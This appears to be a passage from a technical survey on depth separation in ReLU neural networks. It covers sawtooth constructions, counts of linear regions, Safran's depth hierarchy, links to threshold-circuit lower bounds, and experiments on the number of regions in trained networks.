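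Telgarsky's figures include an extra ReLU around every tent, which counts as a layer with one unit but changes nothing on the interval. Without these extra ReLUs, the deep network has $k^3+4$ hidden layers and $2k^3+8$ units. The shallow network's limit of $k$ layers includes the output layer, but the count is loose enough that the theorem also holds for $k$ hidden layers.

Taken literally, the theorem favours depth only for large $k$. At $k=3$ it compares a deep network of 62 units with shallow networks of at most eight, so the shallow networks' failure is unsurprising. The shallow networks are allowed more units than the deep one only when $k$ is at least 12. At $k=12$, a network with 4,096 units in 12 hidden layers cannot approximate the function that the deep network computes with 3,464 units in 1,732 hidden layers.

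For ReLU networks, Telgarsky's bound is far from the best possible. At $k=3$, counting pieces shows that a network with three hidden layers needs more than 2,400 units to bring the error below $1/64$, while the deep network uses 62. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the general lower bound for ReLU networks from order $2^k$ to order $2^{k^2}$. Telgarsky's weaker bound covers many more kinds of shallow network, including those whose units take maxima or compute piecewise polynomials. It also has a counterpart for boosted decision trees, which add up many piecewise-constant functions without composing them and need more than $2^{k^3}$ tree nodes in total.

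The 2015 version of the result concerns classification and has an even shorter proof. Take $2^k$ evenly spaced points and label them alternately 0 and 1. The deep sawtooth labels all of them correctly. A function with $t$ pieces divides the line into at most $2t$ intervals and gives every point in an interval the same label. It therefore mislabels at least a third of the points in any interval that contains three or more. For $k=20$, this means that a network with two hidden layers of 181 units mislabels at least a sixth of the roughly one million points. Telgarsky observes that adding a few units to a flat network corrects a fixed number of points, while adding them to a deep network can correct a fixed fraction.

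### Folding the plane

With several inputs, the first-layer folds lie along hyperplanes, so a one-layer network of $n$ units has at most as many regions as the parts into which $n$ hyperplanes can divide $d$-dimensional space. Zaslavsky's formula from 1975 gives this maximum as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}.$$

In the plane, the $n$th line crosses at most $n-1$ earlier lines, which divide it into at most $n$ segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. Starting from one region, $n$ lines therefore produce at most $1+(1+2+\dots+n)=1+n+\binom n2$ regions. For 24 units, the maximum is $1+24+276=301$.

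Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the same units can gain from being stacked. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n_1,\dots,n_L$ units, with no layer narrower than $d$. Some choice of weights then gives at least

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}\Big\lfloor\frac{n_i}{d}\Big\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{j}$$

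regions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

For two inputs and three layers of eight units, the construction works as follows. Four of the units in the first layer fold the horizontal coordinate, using the zigzag

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3),$$

which goes from 0 to 1 and back twice as $x$ goes from 0 to 4. The other four do the same to the vertical coordinate. Together they lay a grid of 16 squares on top of one another. The second layer folds the resulting square into 16 again, so 256 small squares of the original plane now coincide. The last layer draws eight lines across the folded square and divides it into 37 regions. Unfolding gives $256\times37=9{,}472$ regions, compared with 301 for one layer.

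Comparing the networks by number of units favors the deep one somewhat, because it has 177 parameters and the single layer of 24 units has 97. A single layer with 177 parameters could have 44 units and 991 regions, which is still only about a tenth of 9,472.

Later work has narrowed down the true maximum. Montúfar and colleagues had only the upper bound $2^N$ for $N$ units, which counts every possible combination of units being on and off and is about 16.8 million for 24 units. Looking at one region at a time gives a much better bound. The next eight units can cut each existing region with at most eight lines, into at most 37 parts, so three layers give at most $37^3=50{,}653$ regions. Serra and colleagues also raised the lower bound to $25^2\times37=23{,}125$ by making each group of units repeat one more region, so the maximum for this network is between 23,125 and 50,653.

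### When the order of layers matters, and when one layer wins

These maxima depend on where the narrow layers are. A network with two inputs and 24 units, as before, can make at most 25 regions if the first hidden layer has one unit and the second has 23. The first unit reduces the input to a single number, so all later folds are parallel. Where that unit is off, its output is constant, so the second layer cannot divide that part of the input space. If the layers are swapped, the 23 units in the first layer can already make 277 regions, and the last unit can cut many of them in two.

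Serra and colleagues derive a general upper bound from this effect. For each region, they track how many dimensions remain after inactive units output zero. Later layers can reduce that number but never restore it, so a narrow layer near the input lowers the bound more than an equally narrow one near the output. They found a similar asymmetry when they counted the regions of small trained networks.

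The same loss of dimensions can give a shallow network a higher maximum number of regions than a deep one with the same number of units. If a layer has $N$ units and at least $N$ inputs, its units can switch on and off independently, which gives all $2^N$ combinations. A deep network cannot reach all of them, because its later units depend on what the earlier ones pass on. With 24 inputs, one layer of 24 units can have 16,777,216 regions, while two layers of 12 have at most 9,740,686. Serra and colleagues proved that one layer always has the higher maximum when the deep network's layers are equally wide and it has no more units in total than inputs. For a 784-pixel image, this covers networks of up to 784 hidden units.

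Montúfar's result that depth gives an exponential advantage in the number of linear regions assumes that the input dimension stays fixed while the network grows. Without a condition on the number of inputs, a deeper network doesn't necessarily have more regions. Most practical networks have more hidden units than inputs, so this exception doesn't remove their advantage.

### Squaring a number

Sawtooths are useful even when the target function is smooth. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, approximates the parabola $x^2$ efficiently by adding sawtooths together.

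The method begins with the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. This line is above the parabola, and the gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ¼. Subtracting $g(x)/4$ pulls the line down by exactly that amount at the midpoint and leaves the ends in place. The result follows the parabola at three points instead of two. Each of the two new straight pieces is above the parabola by at most $1/16$, again at its midpoint, and $g^2(x)/16$ corrects both at once because the sawtooth now has two teeth. After $m$ corrections,

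$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{s=1}^{m}\frac{g^s(x)}{4^s}$$

joins $2^m+1$ evenly spaced points of the parabola with straight lines, and its largest error is $4^{-(m+1)}$.

The corrections take little computation because the network computes $g^{s+1}$ by folding $g^s$ once more. In a plain feedforward network, one extra unit per layer can carry the running total. Ten hidden layers with 29 units in total then give an error of $2^{-22}$, or about 0.00000024. Each further layer divides the error by four, so the depth needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is about $\tfrac12\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues, still uses this construction as a basic tool for ReLU networks.

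With one hidden layer, the same accuracy takes far more units. The best straight line on an interval of length $\ell$ misses the parabola by $\ell^2/8$ somewhere. A function with $M$ pieces has a piece of length at least $1/M$, so its error is at least $1/(8M^2)$. To reach an error of $2^{-22}$, it needs at least 725 pieces and therefore at least 724 units.

Yarotsky extends this argument to any fixed number of hidden layers $k$ and to every non-affine function with continuous second derivatives. The number of units must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1/(2k)}$, whereas a network whose depth grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ units for $x^2$. The lower bound weakens quickly as layers are added. For an error of $2^{-22}$, counting pieces shows only that a network with two hidden layers needs at least 52 units, not much more than 29.

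A network that can square can also multiply, because a product is a combination of squares. Deep ReLU networks can therefore approximate any fixed polynomial with a number of units that grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. Yarotsky then uses local polynomials to approximate general smooth functions. For functions of $d$ variables with bounded derivatives up to order $n$, the network needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/n}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ units.

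Here the saving from depth is much smaller. The exponent $d/n$ still grows with the dimension, and Yarotsky shows that depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ cannot remove it for a network that must handle every function in the class. Shallow networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, achieve roughly the same rate, so part of the advantage comes from how badly ReLU handles curves. If $\sigma$ is a smooth function with nonzero second derivative at zero, then

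$$x^2\approx\frac{\sigma(hx)+\sigma(-hx)-2\sigma(0)}{h^2\,\sigma''(0)}$$

for small $h$. One hidden layer with two such units can approximate the parabola on an interval as closely as we like. Telgarsky's sawtooth is stronger evidence for depth in this respect, because units that compute polynomials don't rescue the shallow network.

### Pieces that cannot move independently

The number of linear pieces isn't a good measure of how much a network can learn. The million pieces of the sawtooth come from a network with only 121 parameters, so it can't adjust them one at a time. Changing a weight in the third layer changes every copy of whatever that layer computes. In a one-layer network with a million units, by contrast, each unit has its own breakpoint and change of slope.

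A network with 20 hidden layers of two units can fit the alternating labels on all 1,048,576 evenly spaced points, but it does much worse when each label is chosen by a coin toss. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible labellings of the points, and an upper bound from Telgarsky shows that the network can produce fewer than $2^{80{,}000}$ of them as its parameters vary. It follows that for almost every set of random labels, even the best choice of weights gets more than a third of the points wrong. Always guessing the same label gets about half of them wrong.

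The usual measure of this freedom is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points on which a network can produce every possible labelling. For a ReLU network with $W$ weights, this dimension is at most a constant times $W^2$, however deep the network is. So even when depth makes the number of pieces exponential in $W$, the number of points the network can label freely grows at most quadratically.

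Depth can reduce the number of parameters needed to fit arbitrary data. *The role of depth* (2022), a set of lecture notes from NYU Tandon, describes a construction by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that memorizes any $N$ well-separated points with width 12 and roughly $\sqrt N$ parameters. A network of fixed depth needs about $N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The deep network stores the labels in the digits of fewer numbers, and later layers extract them with the same folding that makes the sawtooth. A single weight may therefore need about $\sqrt N$ bits of precision.

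The sawtooth also depends on precise weights. A plot from NYU Tandon shows that adding a little random noise to the weights removes most of the pieces. Montúfar and colleagues note that every region has positive volume, so a sufficiently small change to the weights destroys none of them. Both are true because the teeth of $g^k$ are so narrow that the largest change that preserves every piece shrinks rapidly as $k$ grows.

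Montúfar and colleagues suggest that the rigidity of folded functions may help deep networks generalize. That is plausible if the target repeats itself in the same way as the folds. For example, if a function takes the same value at $x$ and $1-x$, a network that folds the interval at ½ needs to learn only half of the function and can use each example from one half for the other as well. If the function differs between the two halves, a network with this fold cannot learn it, because every later layer receives identical inputs for $x$ and $1-x$.

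## How much wider must a network be if it has one layer fewer?

Removing a single hidden layer can force a network's width to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. Telgarsky's separation compares networks whose depths are far apart and grow with the problem. If both depths are fixed, functions of one variable cannot require exponentially more width in the shallower network. A fixed-depth network of polynomial width with one input computes a function with only polynomially many pieces, which one hidden layer of polynomial width can also compute. The hard examples for fixed depths therefore use many input variables.

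### Two hidden layers against one

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that some functions of $d$ inputs need exponentially more width with one hidden layer than with two. Their target function is approximately radial, so its value depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with a width of order $d^{19/4}$. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of one variable to that sum. Every network with one hidden layer and width up to $ce^{cd}$ has an average squared error of at least $c$, where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$.

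The proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector, which points in the direction the wave varies and has length equal to its rate of oscillation. A unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$ varies only in the direction $w$, so all its frequencies lie on one line through the origin. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units therefore has frequencies on at most $m$ lines.

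The average squared error also depends on how likely each input is. Eldan and Shamir choose the probability density $\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is the function whose Fourier transform equals 1 on a ball of volume 1 and 0 elsewhere. For a network $f$ and a target $g$, the error is then the squared distance between $f\varphi$ and $g\varphi$, which equals the squared distance between their Fourier transforms. Multiplying $f$ by $\varphi$ blurs each line of frequencies into a tube with the same radius as the ball.

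In high dimensions, a thin tube through the origin covers almost none of the space far from the origin. In the plane, a tube covers a third of a circle with twice the tube's radius, but in 50 dimensions it covers only about $2\times10^{-16}$ of the corresponding sphere. The proof uses a radial target with a fixed share of its frequencies far from the origin. Because the target is radial, those frequencies are spread evenly over all directions, so the network can match almost none of them unless it has exponentially many tubes.

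This argument puts no limit on the size of the weights, and it works for almost any nonlinear function in place of ReLU, even a different one for each unit. But it relies on an unusual input distribution, in which the probability of an input farther than $t$ from the origin falls only in proportion to $1/t$, so the average distance from the origin is infinite.

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, uses a much more ordinary distribution. The input is a pair of vectors $x$ and $x'$, each drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the target is $\sin(\pi d^3\,x\cdot x')$. Two hidden layers can again compute it in stages, since for unit vectors

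$$x\cdot x'=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{(x_i+x_i')^2}{2}-1.$$

The first layer approximates the squares and the second approximates the sine. A width of $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$, with weights no larger than $2\pi d^3$, is enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

A unit in a one-layer network depends on $x$ only through one weighted sum and on $x'$ only through another. Daniely splits functions on the sphere into parts of increasing degree, as a Fourier series splits a function into increasing frequencies. The part of degree $n$ has $N$ independent components, and a function of $x\cdot x'$ gives them all equal weight. The overlap between one unit and that part of the target is therefore at most the unit's magnitude divided by $\sqrt N$. For the degrees that matter here, $\sqrt N$ is $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".

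Large weights could make up for a small overlap, so Daniely has to limit them. With weights of at most $2^d$, a network with one hidden layer needs $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ units to get below a certain constant error. The weight limit is far above any weight in a practical network. The target function is less realistic, because at $d=50$ the sine goes through 125,000 full waves as $x\cdot x'$ runs from $-1$ to 1.

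### A hierarchy at every depth

For about ten years, nobody could extend these results to deeper networks. Radial functions could not provide an extension, because if a radial target has a polynomial-width approximation at any fixed depth, it also has one with two hidden layers. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proved this for radial input distributions that satisfy some mild conditions.

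In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved an exponential gap between every pair of neighbouring depths. For all $d\ge2$ and $k\ge2$, there are a function $f_{k,d}$ with values between 0 and 1 and an input distribution with two properties:

- A network with $k$ hidden layers of width at most $Cd^4$ computes $f_{k,d}$ exactly, where $C$ is a constant.
- Every network with $k-1$ hidden layers and width at most $\dfrac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$ has an average squared error of at least $1/24$, whatever its weights.

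The constant function ½, which needs no units, has an error of $1/12$, so the shallower network can at best halve that error. With $C=1$, the two widths compare as follows.

| Inputs $d$ | $k$ hidden layers: $d^4$ | One hidden layer, $k=2$: more than | Two hidden layers, $k=3$: more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 26,214 | 13,107 |
| 24 | 331,776 | 349,525 | 174,762 |
| 30 | 810,000 | 17.9 million | 8.9 million |
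| 50 | 6.25 million | 11.3 trillion | 5.6 trillion |

At $d=20$ the theorem shows no advantage for depth, because it rules out only shallow networks that are narrower than the deep one. For $k=2$, the shallower network must be wider than the deep one starting at $d=24$, and about 1.8 million times as wide by $d=50$. The estimates in the proof actually give $C \approx 11$, which raises the starting point to about $d=29$.

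The proof starts with a tent function, $h_0(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-|x_1|)$, on the cube where every coordinate is between $-1$ and $1$. One hidden layer of three units computes it. A network with no hidden layers is an affine function, and the best affine approximation to the tent function is the constant $1/2$, with a squared error of $1/12$.

Each further layer makes $2^d$ copies of the previous function $h$. Safran constructs a map $S$ with one hidden layer that sends each of $2^d$ small, separate cubes onto the full cube, so $h(S(x))$ repeats all of $h$ in every small cube. The same folding trick produces the sawtooth.

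Folding each coordinate separately would also make $2^d$ copies, using only about $2d$ units. But those copies would form a regular grid, and the hyperplane $x_1=\tfrac12$ would run through half of them, so a few units in a shallow network could put the right fold in a huge number of copies at once.

Safran prevents this by moving the centres of the copies slightly off the corners of a cube. In three dimensions, a plane can pass through four corners of an ordinary cube, but no plane passes through more than three of the moved centres. In $d$ dimensions, no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of the moved centres, and if the copies are small enough, no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of the copies.

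Most of the deep network's width is used to compute these shifts. To calculate how far to move each corner, the network computes about $d^3$ parities, each indicating whether the number of negative coordinates in a certain group is even or odd. Each parity needs a zigzag with $2d$ breakpoints, so the total is on the order of $d^4$ units.

Now consider a shallower network of width $w$ used to approximate the new function. Its first layer has at most $w$ folds, which meet at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ copies. On each remaining copy, no first-layer unit switches on or off, so the first layer merges with the next, as in Safran's proof for the maximum. The resulting network has one layer fewer and must approximate the previous function, which it does badly by the previous step.

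At $d=50$, for example, a first layer of a million units meets at most one copy in about 22 million. The layer is useless on all the others. Repeating the argument for every layer gives an error of at least

$$\frac1{12}\Big(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

At the largest width the theorem allows, this is at least $1/24$. At a million units it is almost exactly $1/12$ for any moderate $k$, so the shallow network does hardly better than a constant function.

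### Exact computation on the unit cube

Brunck and colleagues proved two months later that two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function exactly. Safran's second theorem shows that such a network may have to be very wide. It gives a function $g_d$ that a network with three hidden layers can compute with widths of at most $Cd^4$, $2d$ and 1. Any network with two hidden layers that matches $g_d$ throughout the cube $(-1,1)^d$ needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ units in its first layer. At $d=50$ that is again about 11.3 trillion units, far too many to build.

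The lower bound comes from points around which the function has the same shape as $\max(0,x,y)$ around the origin. One hidden layer cannot reproduce that shape. If a two-layer network had no first-layer fold through such a point, its two layers would act as one layer near that point, so the network must have a first-layer fold through every such point.

The function $t_d(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|)$ has $2^{d-1}$ of these points on the hyperplane $x_d=0$, so one fold can pass through them all. Safran shifts the points, as in the hierarchy, so that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. The first layer of a network for the shifted function $g_d$ therefore needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ folds.

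This gap disappears if we allow a small error. Safran's bounds on the shifts imply that $g_d$ and $t_d$ differ by at most $1/(32(d-1))$ everywhere, and a network with two hidden layers can compute $t_d$ with $2d+1$ units. So at $d=50$, 101 units are enough to match $g_d$ to within about 0.0006, while matching it exactly takes more than 11 trillion.

### Are the hard functions too strange to matter?

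The main objection to these separations is that nobody would want to compute the functions they use. In the hierarchy, $f_{k,d}$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but its inputs are at an exponential distance from the origin. Shrinking the inputs to an ordinary size makes the function exponentially steep instead. Safran measures the combined effect with the ratio

$$\frac{RL}{I},$$

where $R$ is the greatest distance of an input from the origin, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $I$ is the difference between the largest and smallest output. Rescaling the inputs or outputs doesn't change this ratio. For the exact separation it is at most $2d$. For a sawtooth made of $k$ tents it is of order $2^k$, and for the hierarchy at $k=3$ it is $2^{\Theta(d^3)}$, meaning that the exponent grows in proportion to $d^3$.

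Even at $d=24$ and $k=2$, where the gap in width begins, the construction places its inputs more than $2^{13{,}824}$ from the origin. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about $2^{1024}$. The theorem holds for exact real numbers, but no computer could run this example in standard 64-bit arithmetic.

A network with one hidden layer of width polynomial in $d$ can approximate a target function to any fixed accuracy if inputs are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and the function's Lipschitz constant stays fixed as $d$ grows. Safran attributes this result to Hsu, Sanford, Servedio and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021).

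A cosine expansion shows why. Any such target is a sum of terms $\prod_i\cos(\pi k_i(x_i+1)/2)$, where each $k_i$ is a nonnegative whole number. A function that never changes quickly has little weight on the high frequencies. For a Lipschitz constant $L$ and squared error $\delta$, we can drop every term with

$$k_1^2+\dots+k_d^2>\frac{4L^2}{\pi^2\delta}.$$

Each remaining term involves a limited number of coordinates, so the number of these terms is polynomial in $d$. A product of cosines can be written as a sum of cosines, each applied to a single weighted sum, for example $\cos a\cos b=\tfrac12\cos(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos(a-b)$. One hidden layer can approximate these cosines.

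The number of terms is polynomial in $d$ but can still be very large. With $L=1$ and $\delta=1/24$, the terms can involve up to nine coordinates, so their number grows like $d^9$ and exceeds two billion at $d=50$. The exponent grows with $L^2/\delta$, so the argument gives no polynomial bound if the target becomes steeper or the error has to shrink as $d$ grows.

The result also depends on the input distribution. According to Safran, a 2025 paper by Safran, Reichman and Valiant gives an exponential gap between one and two hidden layers on the unit ball, with the Lipschitz constant and the error both fixed. It assumes only that the shallow network's weights are at most exponential in $d$, which holds for any network trained in practice. Even a slowly varying target can therefore need a second hidden layer for some input distributions. This answers most of the objection for one layer against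 two, although mathematicians still designed the target to be hard. The objection still applies to two layers against three and beyond, because every known exponential gap in approximation between fixed depths at these depths needs some exponential scale.

### What a tamer hierarchy would prove about circuits

Better-behaved examples are hard to find at greater depths because, as Vardi and Shamir showed, they would settle old problems about threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose units, called gates, output 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its depth normally includes the output gate, so the comparison below is in layers of gates.

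The connection requires the target's values to be at most polynomial in $d$, apart from a negligible part. Nearly all inputs must also lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the distribution must not put much probability on extremely small intervals. Suppose that, under these conditions, a target needs more than polynomial width with $h\ge3$ hidden layers but can be approximated with polynomial width at some larger fixed depth.

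Vardi and Shamir round the inputs of the deeper network to a fine grid and imitate its arithmetic in binary. Rounding could change the output a lot where the network is very steep. Along any one coordinate, however, a network of fixed depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many linear pieces, and its output is bounded, so the steep pieces must be short and a random input seldom lands near one. Threshold circuits of polynomial size can multiply and add binary numbers in a fixed number of layers, so such a circuit can carry out nearly all of the deeper network's computation.

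If a polynomial-size circuit with only $h-1$ layers of gates could compute the same function, converting it back would give a polynomial-width ReLU network with $h$ hidden layers that approximates the target. By assumption no such network exists, so no such circuit exists either. This has the following consequences.

| Hidden layers in the shallower network | What a regular separation from some larger fixed depth would prove |
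|---|---|
| 2 | No major circuit result is known to follow |
| 3 | Some larger fixed depth beats two layers of gates with arbitrary weights |
| 4 | Some larger fixed depth beats three layers of gates |
| 5 or more | Some larger fixed depth beats four or more layers of gates |

The natural-proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich described in 1997, applies to the last row. Most proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function rely on a property that the function has but that no function computed by a small circuit has. Typically, many random functions also have this property, and an efficient algorithm can check for it given a table of all the function's values. Such an algorithm could distinguish random functions from those that small circuits compute.

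Cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random functions. Naor and Reingold, and Krause and Lucks, found candidates that need only four layers of threshold gates. If those candidates are secure, no proof of the usual kind can show that a function cannot be computed by polynomial-size threshold circuits with four or more layers.

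Safran's hierarchy avoids these circuit problems because its inputs are so far from the origin that Vardi and Shamir's reduction doesn't apply. Reducing that distance to a polynomial while keeping the function's other properties would bring the problems back for $h\ge3$. Safran therefore suggests first proving a separation between two and three hidden layers, where no barrier is known.

The circuit problems were still open in November 2026. The known separation between two and three layers of gates requires polynomially bounded weights. For two layers with arbitrary weights, *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that some function of $n$ bits needs a circuit of size at least about $n^{2.5}$. The best earlier bounds were below $n^2$. The function comes from $\mathrm{E}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, a class that includes problems requiring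 exponential time, so the known lower bounds are only polynomial even for very hard functions.

With three layers, the bounds are lower still. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites Kane and Williams's 2016 bound of roughly $n^{1.5}$ gates for circuits with polynomial weights and extends it to networks with smooth sigmoid units. A depth separation would need a bound that grows faster than every polynomial.

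AI has recently solved related problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem since the late 1970s. The conjecture states that no polynomial-size circuit that adds and multiplies numbers can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. These proofs don't settle the questions about threshold gates, but they make it risky to assume that those questions will stay open just because they are old.

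### Exact answers from binary inputs

Exact real-valued outputs offer another way around the circuit problems. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, assign a different prime number $p_i$ to each of $n$ input bits and consider the function

$$P(x)=\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}\sqrt{p_i}.$$

A deep network can multiply in one factor at a time. If $a$ is the product so far and $M$ is a large enough number, the next product is

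$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-Mx_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a\sqrt{p_i}-M(1-x_i)\big).$$

The term $M$ switches off the unit that has the wrong value of $x_i$. This takes $n$ hidden layers of two units each if every layer can read the input bits directly. A plain feedforward network needs up to $n$ more units per layer to carry the unused bits forward.

The lower bound comes from counting paths through the network. The weights along each path from an input or a constant to the output have a fixed product. The input bits determine only which paths are active, so every output is the sum of the products for the active paths. With $L$ hidden layers of width $w$, where $w$ is at least $n$, there are at most about $w^{L+1}$ paths.

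By a classical theorem, the $2^n$ possible values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, which means that none of them is a combination of the others with fractions as coefficients. Sums of fewer than $2^n$ path products cannot produce that many independent values. It follows that

$$w^{L+1}\ge c\,2^n$$

for some constant $c>0$, whatever the weights. Any fixed number of layers therefore requires exponential width, and polynomial width requires at least on the order of $n/\log n$ layers.

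For this function, removing one layer can require only about twice the width. Each layer can process a group of bits instead of a single bit, with one unit for each possible setting of the group. A ten-layer network can process 90 bits in groups of nine, using $2^9=512$ units per layer, plus those that carry unused bits. A nine-layer network needs groups of ten, which take 1,024 units each. In Safran's hierarchy, by contrast, removing a layer multiplies the width by millions at $d=50$.

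The bound also relies on unlimited precision, because only the exact value of $P$ requires great depth. Krishnan and Mossel point out that threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can compute $P$ to any polynomial number of binary digits by adding logarithms and then taking the exponential.

Proving a similar bound for functions with yes-or-no outputs would again require solving the circuit problems. For integer $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 1 if $z\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU units can replace any threshold gate. If no fixed-depth, polynomial-width ReLU networks could compute some explicit yes-or-no function, even with weights of polynomially many bits, then no fixed-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits could compute it either.

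## Do random and trained networks come near the maximum number of regions?

Randomly initialized ReLU networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum, and in experiments so far, ordinary training has changed the number only modestly. The networks with exponentially many regions have weights chosen by hand to produce them. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that when the weights are random, the average number of regions along a line depends on the number of units and hardly at all on how many layers they are in.

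### The expected number of regions

In a network with one input, a new linear piece can start only where some unit switches on or off. We can write a unit as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z(x)-b)$, where $z(x)$ is the weighted sum it receives and $b$ is a random threshold. If $b$ has probability density $\rho$, the average number of times that $z$ crosses the threshold between $x=s$ and $x=t$ is

$$\int_s^t |z'(x)|\,\rho(z(x))\,dx.$$

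A steep $z$ passes through more possible thresholds, and a threshold with a wide distribution is less likely to fall near any given level. If the average slope is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ and the threshold's density is at most $C_{\text{bias}}$, each unit adds at most $C_{\text{grad}}C_{\text{bias}}(t-s)$ breakpoints on average. The expected number of pieces therefore grows at most linearly with the number of units, $N$. The same argument applies along any line through a higher-dimensional input space.

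In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the bound to $n$ inputs. In any large enough cube, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}\qquad\text{for }N\ge n,$$

where $T$ depends only on the two constants above. The formula has this form because $n$ folds meet at a corner of a region, and there are about $N^n/n!$ ways to choose $n$ units. The theorem counts activation patterns, so it also limits the number of linear regions.

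The theorem assumes that the weights and thresholds come from a continuous distribution and that no two connections share a weight. Each threshold's distribution must remain spread out even when all the other parameters are known, and the slopes must not become too large. Standard initialization with random biases satisfies these conditions in wide networks. However, the known bound on $C_{\text{grad}}$ grows exponentially with the sum of $1/\text{width}$ over the layers. That sum is about 0.09 for three layers of 32 units and 10 for twenty layers of two units. The theorem therefore does not rule out that depth matters in very deep, narrow networks, which produce a sawtooth with the fewest units. Hanin and Rolnick point out that such networks are numerically unstable and hard to start training.

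In their experiments, the number of regions starts very close to $N$ along a line and close to $N^2/2$ in a plane. For 96 units, these figures compare with the maximum as follows.

| Hidden layers | Typical, along a line | Maximum, along a line | Typical, in a plane | Maximum, in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 96 units | 97 | 97 | 4,657 | 4,657 |
| Three of 32 units | about 96 | 35,937 | about 4,608 | 44 to 148 million |

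Stacking the units raises the maximum in a plane by a factor of more than 9,000 but leaves the typical number almost unchanged.

If a network has fewer units than inputs, the bound becomes $2^N$, which holds for every network with $N$ units. The theorem therefore places no useful limit on the number of regions in the whole image space for a 96-unit network that reads 784-pixel images. The evidence for such networks comes from counting regions on lines and planes through that space.

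### Why random layers do not multiply the folds

The tent map stretches the interval after each fold, and without that stretching the number of regions does not grow exponentially. For example, $|x-\tfrac12|$ folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto the interval from 0 to ½. A later unit that switches inside the shorter interval adds two breakpoints, one in each half of the original interval. But if the unit's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it lands in the shorter interval only half the time, so the unit adds one breakpoint on average, as it would without the fold.

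After $k$ such folds there are $2^k$ copies, all within an interval of length $2^{-k}$. A random threshold falls in that interval with probability $2^{-k}$, so the expected number of new breakpoints is again one. To get exponentially many pieces, a network must either stretch the interval after each fold, which makes its slopes exponentially steep, or place its thresholds in an exponentially small interval.

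Standard initialization gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, which keeps the average squared slope the same from layer to layer. Each unit then adds about as many regions in a late layer as in an early one. But with several hidden layers, the total number of regions varies from one random draw to the next, whereas with one hidden layer and generic weights it is always the same.

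### What training does to the count

The theorem also applies to trained weights if we treat them as random, but nothing guarantees that the constants stay small during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained networks with various layer widths on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 95 to 98% of new digits correctly. During training, they counted regions exactly along lines through the origin and a training image. The number fell slightly at first and then rose again, but it stayed within a small factor of $N$ for all 20 passes through the data. Counts in planes through two training images behaved the same way.

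Recognizing digits may not require many regions, so they also tried tasks where they expected more regions to help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones and trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize them. The networks ended up with slightly more regions when there was more to memorize. They then trained networks of the same size to memorize random yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions started at about 4,608 and rose during training, but never beyond a small multiple of that number. Training failed on the largest sets of points. Changing the learning rate did not produce a much higher count.

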